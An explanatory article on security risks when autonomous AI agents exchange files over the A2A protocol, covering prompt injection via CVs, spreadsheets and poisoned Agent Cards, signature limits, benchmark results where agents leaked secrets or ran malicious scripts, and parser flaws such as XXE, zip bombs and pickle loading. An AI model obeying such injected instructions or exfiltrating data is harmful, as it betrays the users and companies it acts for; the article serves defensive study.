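# Security of Files Exchanged Between Autonomous AI Agents

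## How do AI agents send files to one another?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools such as email, code execution or web requests. A company's agent may now ask an agent at another company for a price, an analysis or software, and the other agent often replies with a file, such as a document, image or archive, or a link to one. In many set-ups, no person looks at the file before the receiving agent gets it. The file may contain code that exploits the program opening it, which has long been a danger with documents. Text inside the file can also change what the receiving agent does next, a danger specific to agents.

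A language model processes a sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text or, in many current models, of images. Its context is everything in that sequence at one moment, including the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, the results of earlier tool calls, and the contents of any file the agent has opened. The software around the model joins all of this into one stream. IBM points out in *What is a prompt injection attack?* that system prompts and user input have the same format, ordinary written language. A model therefore cannot tell them apart by data type and has to rely on its training and the wording.

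SQL injection exploits a similar weakness in databases. An attacker types database commands into a form field, and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the input separate so that the database never interprets it as a command. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025) that language models may never get an equivalent fix. A model only predicts the next token from the text so far, so it has no separate place for data.

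Prompt injection is text or other content that a model reads as data but follows as an instruction. David C gives the example of a recruiting system that uses a model to score each CV against a job's requirements. A candidate hides an instruction in their CV to ignore earlier instructions and approve the application, and the model may follow it. The candidate only needs to be able to send the system a document.

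### The A2A protocol

Agents from different makers need a common format to exchange anything, and the main open standard is the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A). Google released it in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) dates the freeze of version 1.0 to 12 March 2026. An agent reaches tools and data through a separate standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), while A2A covers delegating work to another agent. Its designers assumed that neither agent can see the other's model, memory, tools or plans. A receiving agent therefore knows only what the sending agent states about where a file came from and how it was produced.

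The volume of A2A traffic is hard to judge. The Linux Foundation reported in *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) that the protocol is in production use in supply chains, financial services, insurance and IT operations, but the 150 organisations are supporters of the standard, and some may send very little over it. Mohamed Khalfallah of the consultancy Emerton Data said in TechTarget's *All agentic AI data access, orchestration hinges on these two standards* that users still build agents for single tasks, and that Emerton relies heavily on MCP but so far rather little on A2A.

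An A2A exchange starts when a client agent sends a message to a remote agent. The remote agent can answer at once with a message of its own, or it can open a task, a unit of work with an identifier and a status. Whatever the task produces comes back as an artifact, the protocol's word for an output such as a report or an image. Messages and artifacts both consist of parts, and a part is the smallest piece of content in the system. Under the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, each part holds exactly one of four things:

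| Field | What the part holds |
|---|---|
| `text` | Plain text |
| `data` | A structured value in JSON, a common text format for data |
| `raw` | The bytes of a file |
| `url` | A link to a file |

The sender either puts the file inside the message or sends an address for it. In JSON, raw bytes are encoded as base64, which represents binary data in ordinary characters and makes it about a third longer. The sender may add a `filename` and a `mediaType`, a label such as `image/png` that names the format. Both fields are optional, and both are only the sender's claims about the file. A part has no dedicated field for the file's size or for a digest, a short fingerprint computed from the bytes that changes if the file changes, but the sender can put either in the part's general-purpose `metadata`.

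The project's own library for the Go programming language, documented in pkg.go.dev's *a2a* (2026), makes it easy to leave the labels out. The function that turns a link into a part takes a media type, but the one for raw bytes takes only the bytes. Unless the programmer adds a name and media type separately, the receiver has to work out what the file is.

The file-exchange example in the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* uses both forms. A client sends one message with two parts. The text part asks the remote agent to analyse an image and highlight any faces, and the `raw` part holds the image itself, with the filename `input_image.png` and the media type `image/png`. The remote agent replies with a completed task containing one artifact. The artifact has a single `url` part, whose link points to a storage server and ends in an access token, so the client has to make a separate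 request to get the picture. The artifact's name is `processed_image_with_faces.png`, while the filename in its part is `output.png`. The mismatch is harmless here, but neither name is reliable evidence of what the file contains, because the sender chooses both freely and the protocol does not tie either one to the bytes.

A remote agent can also stream an artifact in chunks and mark the last one, so checking one chunk does not check the whole file. Or it can post the artifact to a web address that the client registered earlier, which means a long job may deliver its file hours after the request, when nobody is waiting for it.

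Whether to embed a file's bytes in a message or send a link usually depends on the file's size. One set of developer documentation, *message format*, recommends embedding files under 100 KB and sending a reference to a shared store for larger ones, to keep messages small. The choice also affects security, because embedded bytes are fixed once the message arrives, while the content behind a link can change until the recipient fetches it.

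### Shared workspaces and attachments

Some agents exchange files by writing to a common workspace instead of addressing each other. Agent Rooms' *Files in rooms* describes a service in which an agent shares text and small files, up to about 256 KB, with a write command, and other agents in the room read them by path. Writing to the same path again creates a new version, so two agents that open the same path at different times may get different text. Larger files are uploaded through a special link, and the service holds them in quarantine, where no agent can read them, until the bytes match the digest and size that the uploader declared. A match shows that the upload is complete, but not that the file is harmless, because the uploader supplied both figures. According to the documentation, users should treat every file as untrusted, especially in rooms where the agents have different owners.

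Email is the older route and the most open one. A mailbox commonly accepts messages from anyone who knows the address, whereas an A2A server must authenticate incoming requests according to the login requirements it has published. An agent with a mailbox receives attachments as a mail program does, and the sender again sets each attachment's filename and content type. Workplace chat systems are less open than email but more open than A2A, since their members have accounts. An attachment there often reaches the agent as a link to the platform's own file store.

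### A quote on its way through a company

Suppose a manufacturer needs 2,000 ball bearings. Its purchasing agent can fetch web addresses, run code, read and change records in the purchasing system, and send messages to other agents in the company, and it holds the credentials for all of this. This arrangement is plausible. IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?* describes an order agent that learns of low stock, contacts outside suppliers' agents over A2A and places orders with them.

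The purchasing agent finds the supplier's agent through its Agent Card, a published description of what an agent does and how to reach it, and asks for a quote. The supplier's agent returns an artifact with two parts. The first contains the bytes of `quote.pdf`, which has a digital signature. The signature is a value that only the holder of the supplier's private key can produce for those bytes, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. The second part is a link to `prices.xlsx`, a spreadsheet of volume discounts.

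When the PDF arrives, the manufacturer's software decodes and stores it. If the software uses the declared filename as a path on disk, the sender chooses where the file is saved and may overwrite another file. If the software uses the declared media type to select the program that handles the file, the sender chooses that program. The purchasing agent may have listed the formats it accepts, but a filter that checks only these labels won't stop a sender who mislabels a file as an accepted format.

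When the supplier's agent sends a link instead of the spreadsheet itself, the purchasing agent's software has to request an address that the supplier's agent chose, from inside the manufacturer's network. A hostile link might point to one of the manufacturer's internal servers, which the supplier could not reach directly. Tricking a program into fetching such an address is called server-side request forgery. If the link points to an external server, whoever runs that server can return a different file for each request, so a scanner that fetches the spreadsheet at 10:00 and an agent that fetches it at 10:01 may get different files.

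Next, the agent generally needs a parser, a program that turns the stored bytes into text or images the model can use. An `.xlsx` file is a ZIP archive of XML documents, and a PDF can contain fonts, images, scripts and other files, so the parser needs a lot of code to process bytes that a stranger chose. A flaw in that code can let the sender take control of the machine before the model reads any of the file. Even a parser with no flaws may return text that a human reader would probably miss, such as white letters on a white page or the contents of a hidden sheet.

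The extracted text then enters the model's context, alongside the manufacturer's own instructions. Suppose a hidden sheet contains a sentence telling whatever agent reads it that the supplier's bank details have changed and the records need updating. The model may treat the sentence as irrelevant text in a price list, or it may act on it. The sentence can also persist into later tasks. A2A groups related tasks under a shared identifier, the `contextId`, which an agent may use to keep the model's context from one task to the next. Text from Monday's spreadsheet could then still be in the context when the model handles Thursday's order.

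If the model acts on the sentence, it produces a tool call requesting a change to the supplier's record. The surrounding program carries out the call with the purchasing agent's credentials, so in the purchasing system the change looks like any other by an authorised agent. Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy, meaning one that uses its own legitimate authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. David C considers language models "inherently confusable" deputies, and says the worst case is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the same tools. By that measure, the same spreadsheet is far more dangerous to an agent that can make payments than to one that can only read prices and draft replies.

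In the last stage, the purchasing agent forwards the two files and its own summary to a finance agent for approval. The purchasing agent is the client here, and A2A gives every message from a client the role `user`. The supplier's words therefore reach the finance agent in a message from a colleague's agent, under a role name that chat systems commonly give to the person making the requests. The standard fields of a part do not record that the text came from outside the company. Rachel Neriya Schifter describes a related gap at the cloud data company Eon in the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*. After moving three specialist agents behind A2A, Eon's team found that the protocol carried neither the identity of the person asking nor enough provenance for a second person to check the answer, though they would choose A2A again.

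A clerk who received the same two files by email would run some of the same risks, such as opening a bad attachment. But the clerk would look at the files, would probably never see the hidden sheet, and might telephone the supplier about a change of bank account. An agent can receive a file and forward it within seconds, for every supplier and at any hour. It passes files on routinely and already has its credentials when a file arrives, whereas the clerk might have to log in to a payment system separately. Under A2A, the finance agent could pause the approval task in a state that calls for further input until a manager has looked at the quote, if the company that runs the agent sets it up that way.

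## What do a sender's signature and an agent's descriptor prove?

The manufacturer's purchasing agent now has a quote digitally signed by the supplier, which it found through an Agent Card that may also be signed. Signatures like these help the manufacturer identify the supplier, but they don't show whether the quote is safe to open or to give to a language model.

A digital signature usually starts from the file's digest, a fixed-length value computed from the file's contents. The common method SHA-256 produces a 256-bit digest, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same one. Matching digests are therefore very strong evidence that two files are identical. But a digest does not identify who sent the file, so an attacker who swaps the file in transit can compute the replacement's digest and swap that too.

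A signature ties a file's bytes to the holder of a private key. For a message *m*, the signer computes a signature *s* = Sign(private key, *m*), usually by applying the key to the digest of *m*. The recipient computes Verify(public key, *m*, *s*), which returns true only if someone with the private key produced *s* from exactly those bytes. Verification uses only these three inputs and doesn't check what *m* does when a program opens it or a model reads it, so a signed virus can pass as easily as a harmless file.

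The recipient also has to know whose public key it is using. Companies often use a certificate for this, in which an authority that both sides trust vouches that the key belongs to a particular company or domain.

### Signing an Agent Card

A2A defines a standard signature for the Agent Card, a JSON document that a client usually reads before any other contact with the agent. According to *Card Signing*, part of the documentation for the agent-building framework AG2, someone who can alter the card can send the client's requests to a different host, remove a login requirement or advertise skills the agent lacks.

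JSON makes signing slightly awkward, because the same data can appear with its fields in a different order or with different spacing, and a signature covers exact bytes. Both sides therefore have to convert the card to one agreed form. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* sets out the procedure:

1. The supplier's software removes the `signatures` field from the card, since a signature cannot cover itself, and drops certain fields that still have their default values.
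2. It rewrites the rest under RFC 8785, the JSON Canonicalization Scheme, which sorts the fields, strips unnecessary spaces and fixes one way to write each number and string.
3. It writes a short header that names the signing algorithm and the key (`kid`). The header may also give a web address for the public key (`jku`).
4. It encodes the header and the card, joins them with a full stop and signs the result with the private key. This format is called JSON Web Signature. The header and signature then go into the card's `signatures` field.
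5. The client receives the card, takes out the signature and obtains the public key, either from the address in the header or from its own store of trusted keys.
6. The client strips and rewrites the card in the same way as the supplier did, and checks the signature against the result.

How far a client can trust a signed card depends mostly on how it obtains the key. The signer writes the header, including the key's address, so an impostor can write a card in the supplier's name, sign it with a new key and publish the matching public key on their own server. A client that accepts whatever key the header points to will find that signature valid. The client needs an independent reason to connect the key with the supplier, such as having received it from the supplier with the contract, or finding it at an address on a domain that the manufacturer already knows. Ghumare likewise says that signing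 protects the card's integrity, and that the client must decide separately whether to delegate work to the organisation behind the key.

An outdated card can also pass verification, because the required header fields do not include a date. A two-year-old card with an address the supplier has since given up still verifies if the client still accepts the key. The specification forbids clients to use expired or revoked keys, but this helps only once the supplier has withdrawn the old key.

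The A2A v1.0 specification allows operators to sign their agent cards but does not require it, and recommends that clients verify signatures when they are present. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for legal infrastructure for AI agents, reports the same, based on the specification as it stood on 2 November 2026.

If a client checks signatures only when they are present, an attacker who alters the card can avoid the check by deleting the signature. AG2 gives this as the reason its client rejects every unsigned card once the developer has set up a verifier. The developer has to set up that verifier, and the operator of the other agent has to turn on signing separately. The code for both comes in an extra package that AG2's basic A2A installation does not include.

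### What each check covers

A valid card signature is easy to confuse with other checks that take place in the same exchange.

| Check | Whom it identifies | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| TLS certificate | The operator of the server that the client reached | The connection, while it lasts |
| Caller's credentials | The client making a request | That request |
| Signed Agent Card | The holder of the key that signed the card | The text of the card |
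| Signature over a message and its attachments | The holder of the key that signed the message | The message and any file bytes or digests inside it |

TLS encrypts connections to web addresses that begin with `https`. A2A requires encrypted connections in production and recommends that clients check the server's certificate. TLS protects the quote from tampering only while it travels between the two servers. When the purchasing agent forwards the quote to the finance agent, nothing from the original connection goes with it. A card signature lasts longer because it stays with the card in a cache or a registry.

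The purchasing agent sends a credential, such as a token, with each request. The supplier can use it to identify who is asking, but the manufacturer learns nothing from it about the reply.

The signature on an agent's card does not cover files that the agent sends later. The supplier may have signed its card in January, before it wrote the quote in June. Together, TLS and a signed card can establish that the manufacturer reached the address in a genuine card. To tie itself to the quote, the supplier must sign the quote or the message that contains it. A2A v1.0 has no standard field for such a signature. The two companies can agree on an extension, or the supplier can sign the file directly, as it did with `quote.pdf`. That signature does not cover the linked spreadsheet, `prices.xlsx`.

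Some products add their own message signatures. The wiki page *A2A Protocol* lists Oktsec, which gives each agent a key pair and signs the sender, recipient, content and timestamp together. Signing the recipient prevents an attacker from passing off a message to one agent as a message to another, and signing the timestamp lets the recipient reject old messages. But if a message only links to a file, the signature covers the file's address and not the file itself.

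### How a harmful file gets a valid signature

A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed the file's bytes. A harmful file can have a valid signature even if the cryptography has no flaws.

The signer may be dishonest. Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, describe an attacker who registers a domain and publishes an Agent Card on it, which is cheap and requires no break-in. The attacker can also obtain a TLS certificate for the domain and generate a signing key. Every check will then succeed, because the attacker controls both the domain and the key.

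An honest supplier can also lose control of its key. A thief who copies it can sign files in the supplier's name until the supplier notices and its customers stop accepting the key. An attacker who has hijacked the supplier's agent may not need a copy. If the agent's software signs outgoing files automatically, it will also sign a malicious spreadsheet.

In other cases nobody at the supplier does anything wrong and its systems are intact. Suppose the supplier's agent builds `prices.xlsx` from a steelmaker's data feed, and somebody has hidden an instruction in one of the feed's comment fields. The agent copies the comment into the spreadsheet and signs the file. The signature correctly identifies the supplier, but the manufacturer cannot tell from it that the instruction came from somewhere else.

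If the supplier signs a message containing only a link to `prices.xlsx`, the signature stays valid even when the file behind the link changes. A simple remedy is for the supplier to include the spreadsheet's digest in the signed message and for the manufacturer to reject any download whose digest differs. If a scanner and an agent both check the digest, this also ensures that they work on the same file. The check does not help if the spreadsheet was already harmful when the supplier computed the digest.

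Software publishers have had the same trouble with signed malware. Stuxnet, a worm discovered in 2010 that damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran, installed Windows drivers with valid signatures made using keys stolen from two Taiwanese hardware companies. In 2020 the American company SolarWinds sent thousands of customers a backdoored update to its network-monitoring software. Intruders had inserted the backdoor while the company's systems were building the update. SolarWinds then signed the update with its own key, so customers who checked the signature would have found it valid.

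### The agent's account of itself

An Agent Card is a set of claims by the agent's own operator. Red Hat's *Who's really calling?* (2026) compares it to a business card, because anyone can print one that describes them as a doctor. A signature can confirm who made the claims, but an agent that advertises careful financial analysis may do the work badly or do something else with the documents it receives. A2ASecBench, a set of security tests for A2A systems, includes spoofed cards and agents that hide some of their capabilities.

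The card is also untrusted text. A client's model commonly reads the names and descriptions on several cards to choose an agent, so an instruction in a description can reach the model before the agents exchange any files. Ghumare reports two attacks from an analysis by the security company Palo Alto Networks. In one, the attacker copies a trusted card and changes only the address, and checking the signature against a known key would detect the change. In the other, the attacker writes instructions into the descriptions or example requests. If the agent's own operator wrote and signed those instructions, the signature is valid.

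The network-testing company Keysight demonstrated the second attack in March 2026. Its *Agent Card Poisoning* (2026) describes a simulated hotel booking in which a host agent could fetch web pages, send data to web addresses, run Python code and delegate tasks to other agents. The host had already collected agent cards from remote agents, and the description in one contained malicious instructions. A user then asked for a hotel room and supplied a name, travel dates and payment card details. To plan the booking, the host gave its model the request, all the stored agent cards and the list of tools.

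Following the model's plan, the host first sent the whole booking, including the payment details, to an outside address named in the poisoned card. It then delegated the booking to the hotel agent, as the user wanted. The host was allowed to use the tools for both steps, and the user could have received a normal booking without noticing the theft.

Keysight does not name the model or give a success rate, and it sells a product that runs this test. Its demonstration shows that the attack can work, but not how often. The host's design contributed a good deal, because it inserted the full text of every card into the model's context and its tools could send customer data to an address that had no role in the booking. If the remote agent's operator had signed the poisoned card, verification would have succeeded and the model would have read the same text.

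Public cards seem to contain few attacks so far. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues probed 36.1 million internet domains and found 310 valid Agent Cards. Two annotators judged 282 of them benign, 27 suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card advertised a cryptocurrency agent and included an instruction to make that agent the reader's top recommendation, which is closer to aggressive advertising than to theft. The survey missed cards that companies share only privately, and the annotators judged each card's text without testing the agent behind it.

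The same researchers tried using language models to screen cards. They made ten altered copies of each of 60 benign cards from the survey, inserting a different kind of attack into each copy. The best of nine models, GPT-5.5, detected 97.0% of the 600 altered cards and wrongly flagged one of the 60 originals. It did less well on the cards as the survey found them, detecting 25 of the 28 suspicious or malicious ones and flagging 5.0% of the benign ones. Because benign cards were so much more common, about a third of its warnings were false. On a separate set of 260 invented attack cards, detection ranged from 25.8% to 92.3% depending on the model. The researchers acknowledge that an operator can publish a harmless card and have the agent misbehave once it receives work.

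### Familiar senders and familiar files

A verified identity could do harm if it makes an agent less careful. *CLAWSAFETY* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents treat material from sources that look trustworthy, though it did not test digital signatures. Its 120 attack cases covered five professional settings: software engineering, finance, healthcare, law and the running of computer infrastructure. Each setting had 50 to 60 realistic files and a cast of colleagues. In each case, the attacker could place material in only one channel: an email that seemed to come from a colleague, a web page, or a "skill" file, which is a set of working instructions that the agent reads from its own workspace.

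The researchers ran five models in OpenClaw, a popular personal agent, and also ran one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6, in two other agent frameworks. Each case was a 64-turn conversation, with about 45 turns of ordinary work before the attack. They ran each case three times, for a total of 2,520 runs, and counted an attack as successful only if the agent fully completed the harmful action.

Attacks through skill files succeeded in 69.4% of cases on average, compared with 60.5% for email and 38.4% for web pages. In OpenClaw, the overall rate ranged from 40.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 75.0% for GPT-5.1. All five models are now well behind the best available, so the exact rates may not hold for current ones. The researchers also refined the attacks separately for each channel, so trust in the channel explains only part of the difference. In one of the other frameworks, attacks on Sonnet 4.6 succeeded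 in 62.5% of cases through email and 50.0% through skill files.

In one case study, Wei and colleagues took a script that the workspace's documents already mentioned and replaced it with a malicious version under the same name. Sonnet 4.6 ran it without looking at the contents again. When they supplied an equivalent script as a new file, the agent read it, worked out what it did and refused to run it. They conclude that agents trust a file that has an established place in the workspace and don't review it. They do not give a success rate for this comparison, so it only illustrates the problem. A digest would have helped here, since the replacement would not have matched the digest of the original. It would be less useful for a supplier's monthly price list, which is supposed to change.

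The researchers measured the effect of familiar names more precisely in a small sample of eight cases, each with five planted secrets that Sonnet 4.6 could leak. When the workspace named colleagues whose names matched the email senders, the agent leaked all 40 secrets. When the researchers replaced the names with job titles and left the malicious content unchanged, it leaked 19. The agent seems to have treated a match between sender and colleague as a reason to comply. A note in the context that a supplier's signature is valid might have a similar effect, though the study did not test this.

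The agents defended themselves by comparing sources. An agent rejected a fraudulent bank routing number that appeared in a single email because five other files contradicted it. The fraud worked after the researchers planted the fraudulent number in five places, including meeting notes and an audit trail. An attacker who controls a supplier's systems could easily produce that kind of agreement by sending a quote, an invoice and a covering message that all contain the same false account number, each with a valid signature.

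### What verified identity is good for

Signatures are still useful. A company that can verify senders can keep an allowlist, refuse files from everyone else, and limit what unverified agents may reach. In Red Hat's system for managing agents, an agent with a verified card gets broad network access, while an unverified one can exchange only the traffic needed to manage it.

Signatures also help after something goes wrong. If the supplier reports a stolen key, the manufacturer can reject new files signed with it and look for any it has already accepted. A signed file is good evidence in a dispute, too. A supplier with a contract and a reputation has more to lose from sending malware than an anonymous sender does, so files from verified suppliers are probably safer on average.

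How much safer matters less than it might seem when the volume is large. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1 in 500 files from unknown senders is harmful, but only 1 in 20,000 from verified suppliers. A large manufacturer that receives 50,000 files a month would expect 100 harmful ones from unknown senders. From verified suppliers it would expect:

50,000 × 1/20,000 = 2.5 harmful files a month

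Accepting files only from verified suppliers has reduced the danger by a factor of 40, a large gain for little effort. But the manufacturer still expects 30 harmful files a year, and if they arrive independently, the chance of at least one in any given month is about 92%. One file is enough to cause harm if an agent that can change bank details acts on it. All of these files have valid signatures, so checking the signatures again will not find them.

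### Build provenance and capability attestation

Two newer kinds of evidence might narrow the gap. One is build provenance, a signed record of how a file was produced. Red Hat's *Who really built that?* (2026) applies it to Agent Cards with Sigstore, a free signing service. The build system proves its identity to Sigstore, receives a certificate valid for a few minutes, and signs the card together with a record of the source code and build process that produced it. A public log then records the signing, and the build system discards the private key.

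This leaves no long-lived key to steal, and a card that someone alters after the build no longer matches its signature. Red Hat also checks separately that the running agent is the one entitled to serve the card. Even with enforcement switched on, however, the current version rejects a card whose provenance fails verification but accepts a card with no provenance, so that teams can adopt signing gradually. An attacker who can replace the card could therefore get past the check by omitting the provenance. Provenance would also have done little against an intrusion like the one at SolarWinds, because the compromised build system would have signed a genuine record of its own work.

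A supplier could attach a similar record to a file. The record for `prices.xlsx` would list the program that made the spreadsheet and the steelmaker's feed that supplied the data. The manufacturer could then decline files that draw on sources it has not vetted. This would help most when an honest agent passes on someone else's material. It depends on the supplier's software recording every source accurately, and on the manufacturer's software keeping that information with the data after the file arrives, for instance as provenance labels.

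Capability attestation means that someone other than an agent's operator vouches for what the agent can do. Red Hat says that neither of its two checks proves that an agent has the skills it claims, and leaves that to later work. *Cartograph* (2026) offers a partial version for the tool servers that agents use. The system's operator, rather than the server's publisher, generates the description that agents search and signs the finished card. The operator may use the publisher's text as a hint but never copies it word for word. Signing 22 cards took less than 50 milliseconds, so signing time is not an obstacle.

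An attacker can no longer place exact wording in front of the client's model this way, although a misleading hint could still influence the operator's description. The client also has to trust the operator, and a description is weaker evidence than a test of what the server does. Even a thorough test shows only how the server behaved at the time. A supplier's agent could pass in January and send a poisoned spreadsheet in June, so the manufacturer has to examine the spreadsheet itself.

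## What can a file do to the software that opens it?

Before a model can read `prices.xlsx`, the manufacturer's software has to open it, and a hostile file can do damage at that point. The attacker doesn't need to manipulate the model. Most of the techniques are older than AI agents and also work against office computers and web servers.

Teams that build agents usually use open-source libraries to turn files into text, and rarely write their own parsers. Libraries that handle many file formats include Apache Tika, Unstructured, Docling and Microsoft's MarkItDown. In 2025 and 2026, researchers disclosed flaws in all four or in software closely tied to them. A disclosed flaw usually gets an identifier in the public CVE catalogue and a severity score from 0 to 10 under the CVSS scheme, where 9.0 or more counts as critical.

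### Parser flaws

An image file records its width and height, and a parser uses these figures to calculate how much memory to reserve. If the figures are false and the parser doesn't check them, the image data can run past the reserved space and overwrite other parts of the program's memory. An attacker who chooses the data carefully can make the program run malicious code. In 2021 the Israeli spyware company NSO Group exploited a flaw of this type in Apple's code for reading images inside PDFs. iPhones processed the file as soon as it arrived in a message, so the owner did not have to tap anything. An agent that opens every attachment on arrival is exposed to attack in much the same way.

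Java and Python, the main languages of these four libraries, guard against most such memory errors, although Python libraries often pass images and compressed data to code in less protected languages. Neither language prevents logic errors, where the parser works as its programmer intended but the programmer did not consider hostile files. *CVE-2026-66755* (Allison, 2026) describes a logic error in Tika's parser for ISA-Tab, a format for scientific datasets. The main file of an ISA-Tab dataset lists the dataset's other files. Tika did not check that those files were inside the dataset's folder, so a hostile dataset could list any file that Tika had permission to read, and Tika would copy that file's contents into the extracted text.

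The attacker has to get the dataset into a folder that Tika will later parse. An agent that unpacks a supplier's archive and runs Tika over the result does this for the attacker. The stolen text might sit unread in an ordinary search index, but an agent gives it to a model and may repeat it in a reply. A purchasing agent that writes back to ask about an odd line in a quote could send the supplier one of the manufacturer's passwords.

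### References to other files

Many modern documents contain XML, a text format that lets a document define entities, which are short names for longer pieces of text. An external entity takes its text from another file or a web address. A parser that follows external entities will therefore read local files or contact servers that the sender chooses.

Tika did so when a PDF contained an XFA form, a form written in XML. Attackers could use this to obtain sensitive information or send requests to internal servers, according to Ubuntu's *USN-8324-1* (2026). The first advisory placed the flaw in Tika's PDF module, but the faulty code was in the library's shared core. In December 2025, *CVE-2025-66516* (2025), an entry in OSV, a public database of open-source flaws, explained that companies that had upgraded only the PDF module were still exposed. OSV rates the severity 9.8, while The Hacker News'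 *Critical XXE Bug CVE-2025-66516 (CVSS 10.0) Hits Apache Tika, Requires Urgent Patch* (2025) reported the maximum of 10.0. Ubuntu published its notice of a fix more than five months later.

Apache Tika's *Security* page lists earlier external-entity flaws in several of its parsers, up to version 1.12. The flaw in XFA forms goes back to version 1.13. The page has more than 50 entries and describes itself as incomplete. Most entries concern files that trap a parser in an endless loop or exhaust its memory.

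Entities can exhaust memory too. Suppose the first entity is a three-letter word, and each of nine further entities consists of ten copies of the one before. The last then expands to

10⁹ × 3 = 3 billion characters

from a file of less than a kilobyte. Docling's parser for US patent files had no protection against external entities or this kind of expansion, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-240* (2026). The severity score of 7.5 counts only the loss of service, although the same entry says that a hostile patent file could also read files from the server.

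A Word document can also link to an image file instead of containing it. According to OSV's *CVE-2025-11849* (2025), the Word converter mammoth treated the link as a path on the machine it was running on and put whatever it found there into the output. MarkItDown relies on mammoth, according to hsiangjenli, in *[note] MarkItDown*, so a team using MarkItDown can be exposed to this flaw without having chosen mammoth.

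GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Docling package* lists similar faults in how Docling handled OpenDocument, LaTeX and HTML files. The HTML fault could be exploited only if an operator had turned on fetching of local or remote resources. OSV's *CVE-2026-47214* (2026) gives its severity and the version that fixed it. The document converter Pandoc fetches any page or local file that an HTML document embeds as a frame. Pandoc's *A note on security* warns about this and describes a sandbox option that prevents several such leaks but also stops Pandoc from including images in some output formats.

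### Archives

A ZIP archive can shrink repetitive data by a factor of about 1,000, so a 10-megabyte archive may expand to 10 gigabytes on disk. Putting archives inside archives can increase the expansion further. A receiver that limits only the size of the incoming file will accept such an archive. Unstructured had this weakness in a compressed format it uses for its own results. Aikido (2026), a security company, rated the risk as low.

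Even a limit on the unpacked contents can fail if the software applies it too late. Docling limited the number of files in METS-GBS archives, a format for scanned books, but it built the complete list of files in memory before checking the count. A small archive with a vast number of empty files could therefore exhaust the memory. An earlier flaw in the same component, described in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2144*, let a hostile archive read local files or fill the disk.

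An archive also stores a name for each file, and that name can include a path that leads outside the destination folder. Software that follows the path may overwrite a program or a settings file elsewhere on the machine. Email attachment names carry the same risk. Unstructured used the attachment names in Outlook `.msg` files without checking them, according to OSV's *GHSA-gm8q-m8mv-jj5m* (2026). An attacker could replace a scheduled job or a Python package with code that would run later. This affected only installations that had switched on attachment processing, but an agent that reads a mailbox may well need that feature. The fix keeps only the last component of each name, removes control characters and replaces anything still unsafe with "unknown", according to SemanticDiff's *fix* page.

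Checking names is not enough when an archive contains symbolic links, entries that point to another location. Unpacking the archive can first create a harmlessly named link to an outside folder and then write a file through it. OSV's *GHSA-9q28-ghcr-c4x3* (2026) describes how symbolic links defeated an extraction function written specifically to make unpacking safe in PraisonAI, a framework for building agents.

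### False labels and files with two formats

Since the sender chooses a file's name and media type, cautious software identifies the format from the bytes instead. That helps, but the sender can still choose which parser opens the file by choosing its contents. NSO Group's file had a name ending in `.gif`, but Apple's software ignored the name, recognised a PDF and passed it to the vulnerable PDF code. A library that detects formats automatically may likewise pass a file to any parser it has enabled. A supplier's agent could send a machinery manufacturer patent files or scanned books, even though the manufacturer has no use for them. Docling checked the number of files too late, so format detection itself could exhaust memory before the software could reject the format.

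Some files, known as polyglots, are valid in two formats at once. Many PDF readers accept a header that comes slightly after the start of the file, and ZIP readers look for the table of contents at the end, so an attacker can make one file that works as both. A scanner might treat it as a PDF and find two harmless pages, and the next program might unpack it as an archive. Comparing digests will not reveal the mismatch, because both programs read the same bytes.

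### Files that contain programs

Macros are small programs stored inside office documents. Excel workbooks can hold them in the `.xlsm` format but not in `.xlsx`. Text-extraction libraries generally ignore macros, so the danger arises when an agent opens the workbook in a full office program or forwards it to a colleague who does. Since 2022, Microsoft Office has by default blocked macros in files from the internet, which it recognises by a tag that browsers and mail programs add to downloads. An agent's own download code may not add this tag, so a workbook that the agent puts in a shared folder could look like an internal file.

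A program can save one of its internal data structures as bytes, called a serialised object, and rebuild it later. Python's usual format for this, pickle, stores instructions for rebuilding the data. Those instructions can call almost any function, so loading a pickle file from a stranger amounts to running a program the stranger wrote.

A PDF could trigger this in pdfminer.six, a text extractor that MarkItDown also uses. PDFs refer to tables that translate character codes, and pdfminer.six kept its tables as pickle files in its own folder. Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-64512* (2025) explains that a hostile PDF could name a different folder and make the library load a pickle file from there. The attacker has to get that pickle file somewhere the library can reach. An agent might put it there by storing everything a supplier sends under the supplier's chosen filenames.

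Docling's core library had a related fault with YAML, a text format for structured data. vuln.today's *CVE-2026-24009* (2026) notes that an attacker could exploit it only if the application used an old version of the YAML parser.

Language models are often shared as files, and some of the formats used are based on pickle. An agent that downloads a model in one of these formats from another agent could run hostile code just by loading it. Formats such as safetensors avoid this by storing only numbers and a short description of them, but they do not guarantee that the model will behave well. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) distinguishes malware in a model package from harmful behaviour trained into the weights.

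These are the severity scores and fixes for the main flaws in document libraries:

| Software | Hostile input | Severity | Fixed in | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apache Tika | PDF with an XFA form | 9.8 or 10.0 | 3.2.2 (core) | OSV, The Hacker News |
| Apache Tika | ISA-Tab dataset | None given | 3.3.2 | Allison |
| Unstructured | Outlook message with attachments | 9.8 | 0.18.18 | OSV |
| Unstructured | Compressed results file | Low | 0.20.8 | Aikido |
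| Docling | US patent XML | 7.5 | 2.74.0 | OSV |
| Docling | METS-GBS archive (earlier flaw) | 7.1 | 2.91.0 | OSV |
| Docling | HTML page | 7.1 | 2.94.0 | OSV |
| Docling's core library | YAML document | 8.1 | 2.48.4 | vuln.today |
| pdfminer.six | PDF naming a pickle file | 8.6 | 20251107 | Ubuntu |
| mammoth | Word file with a linked image | 5.4 | 1.11.0 | OSV |

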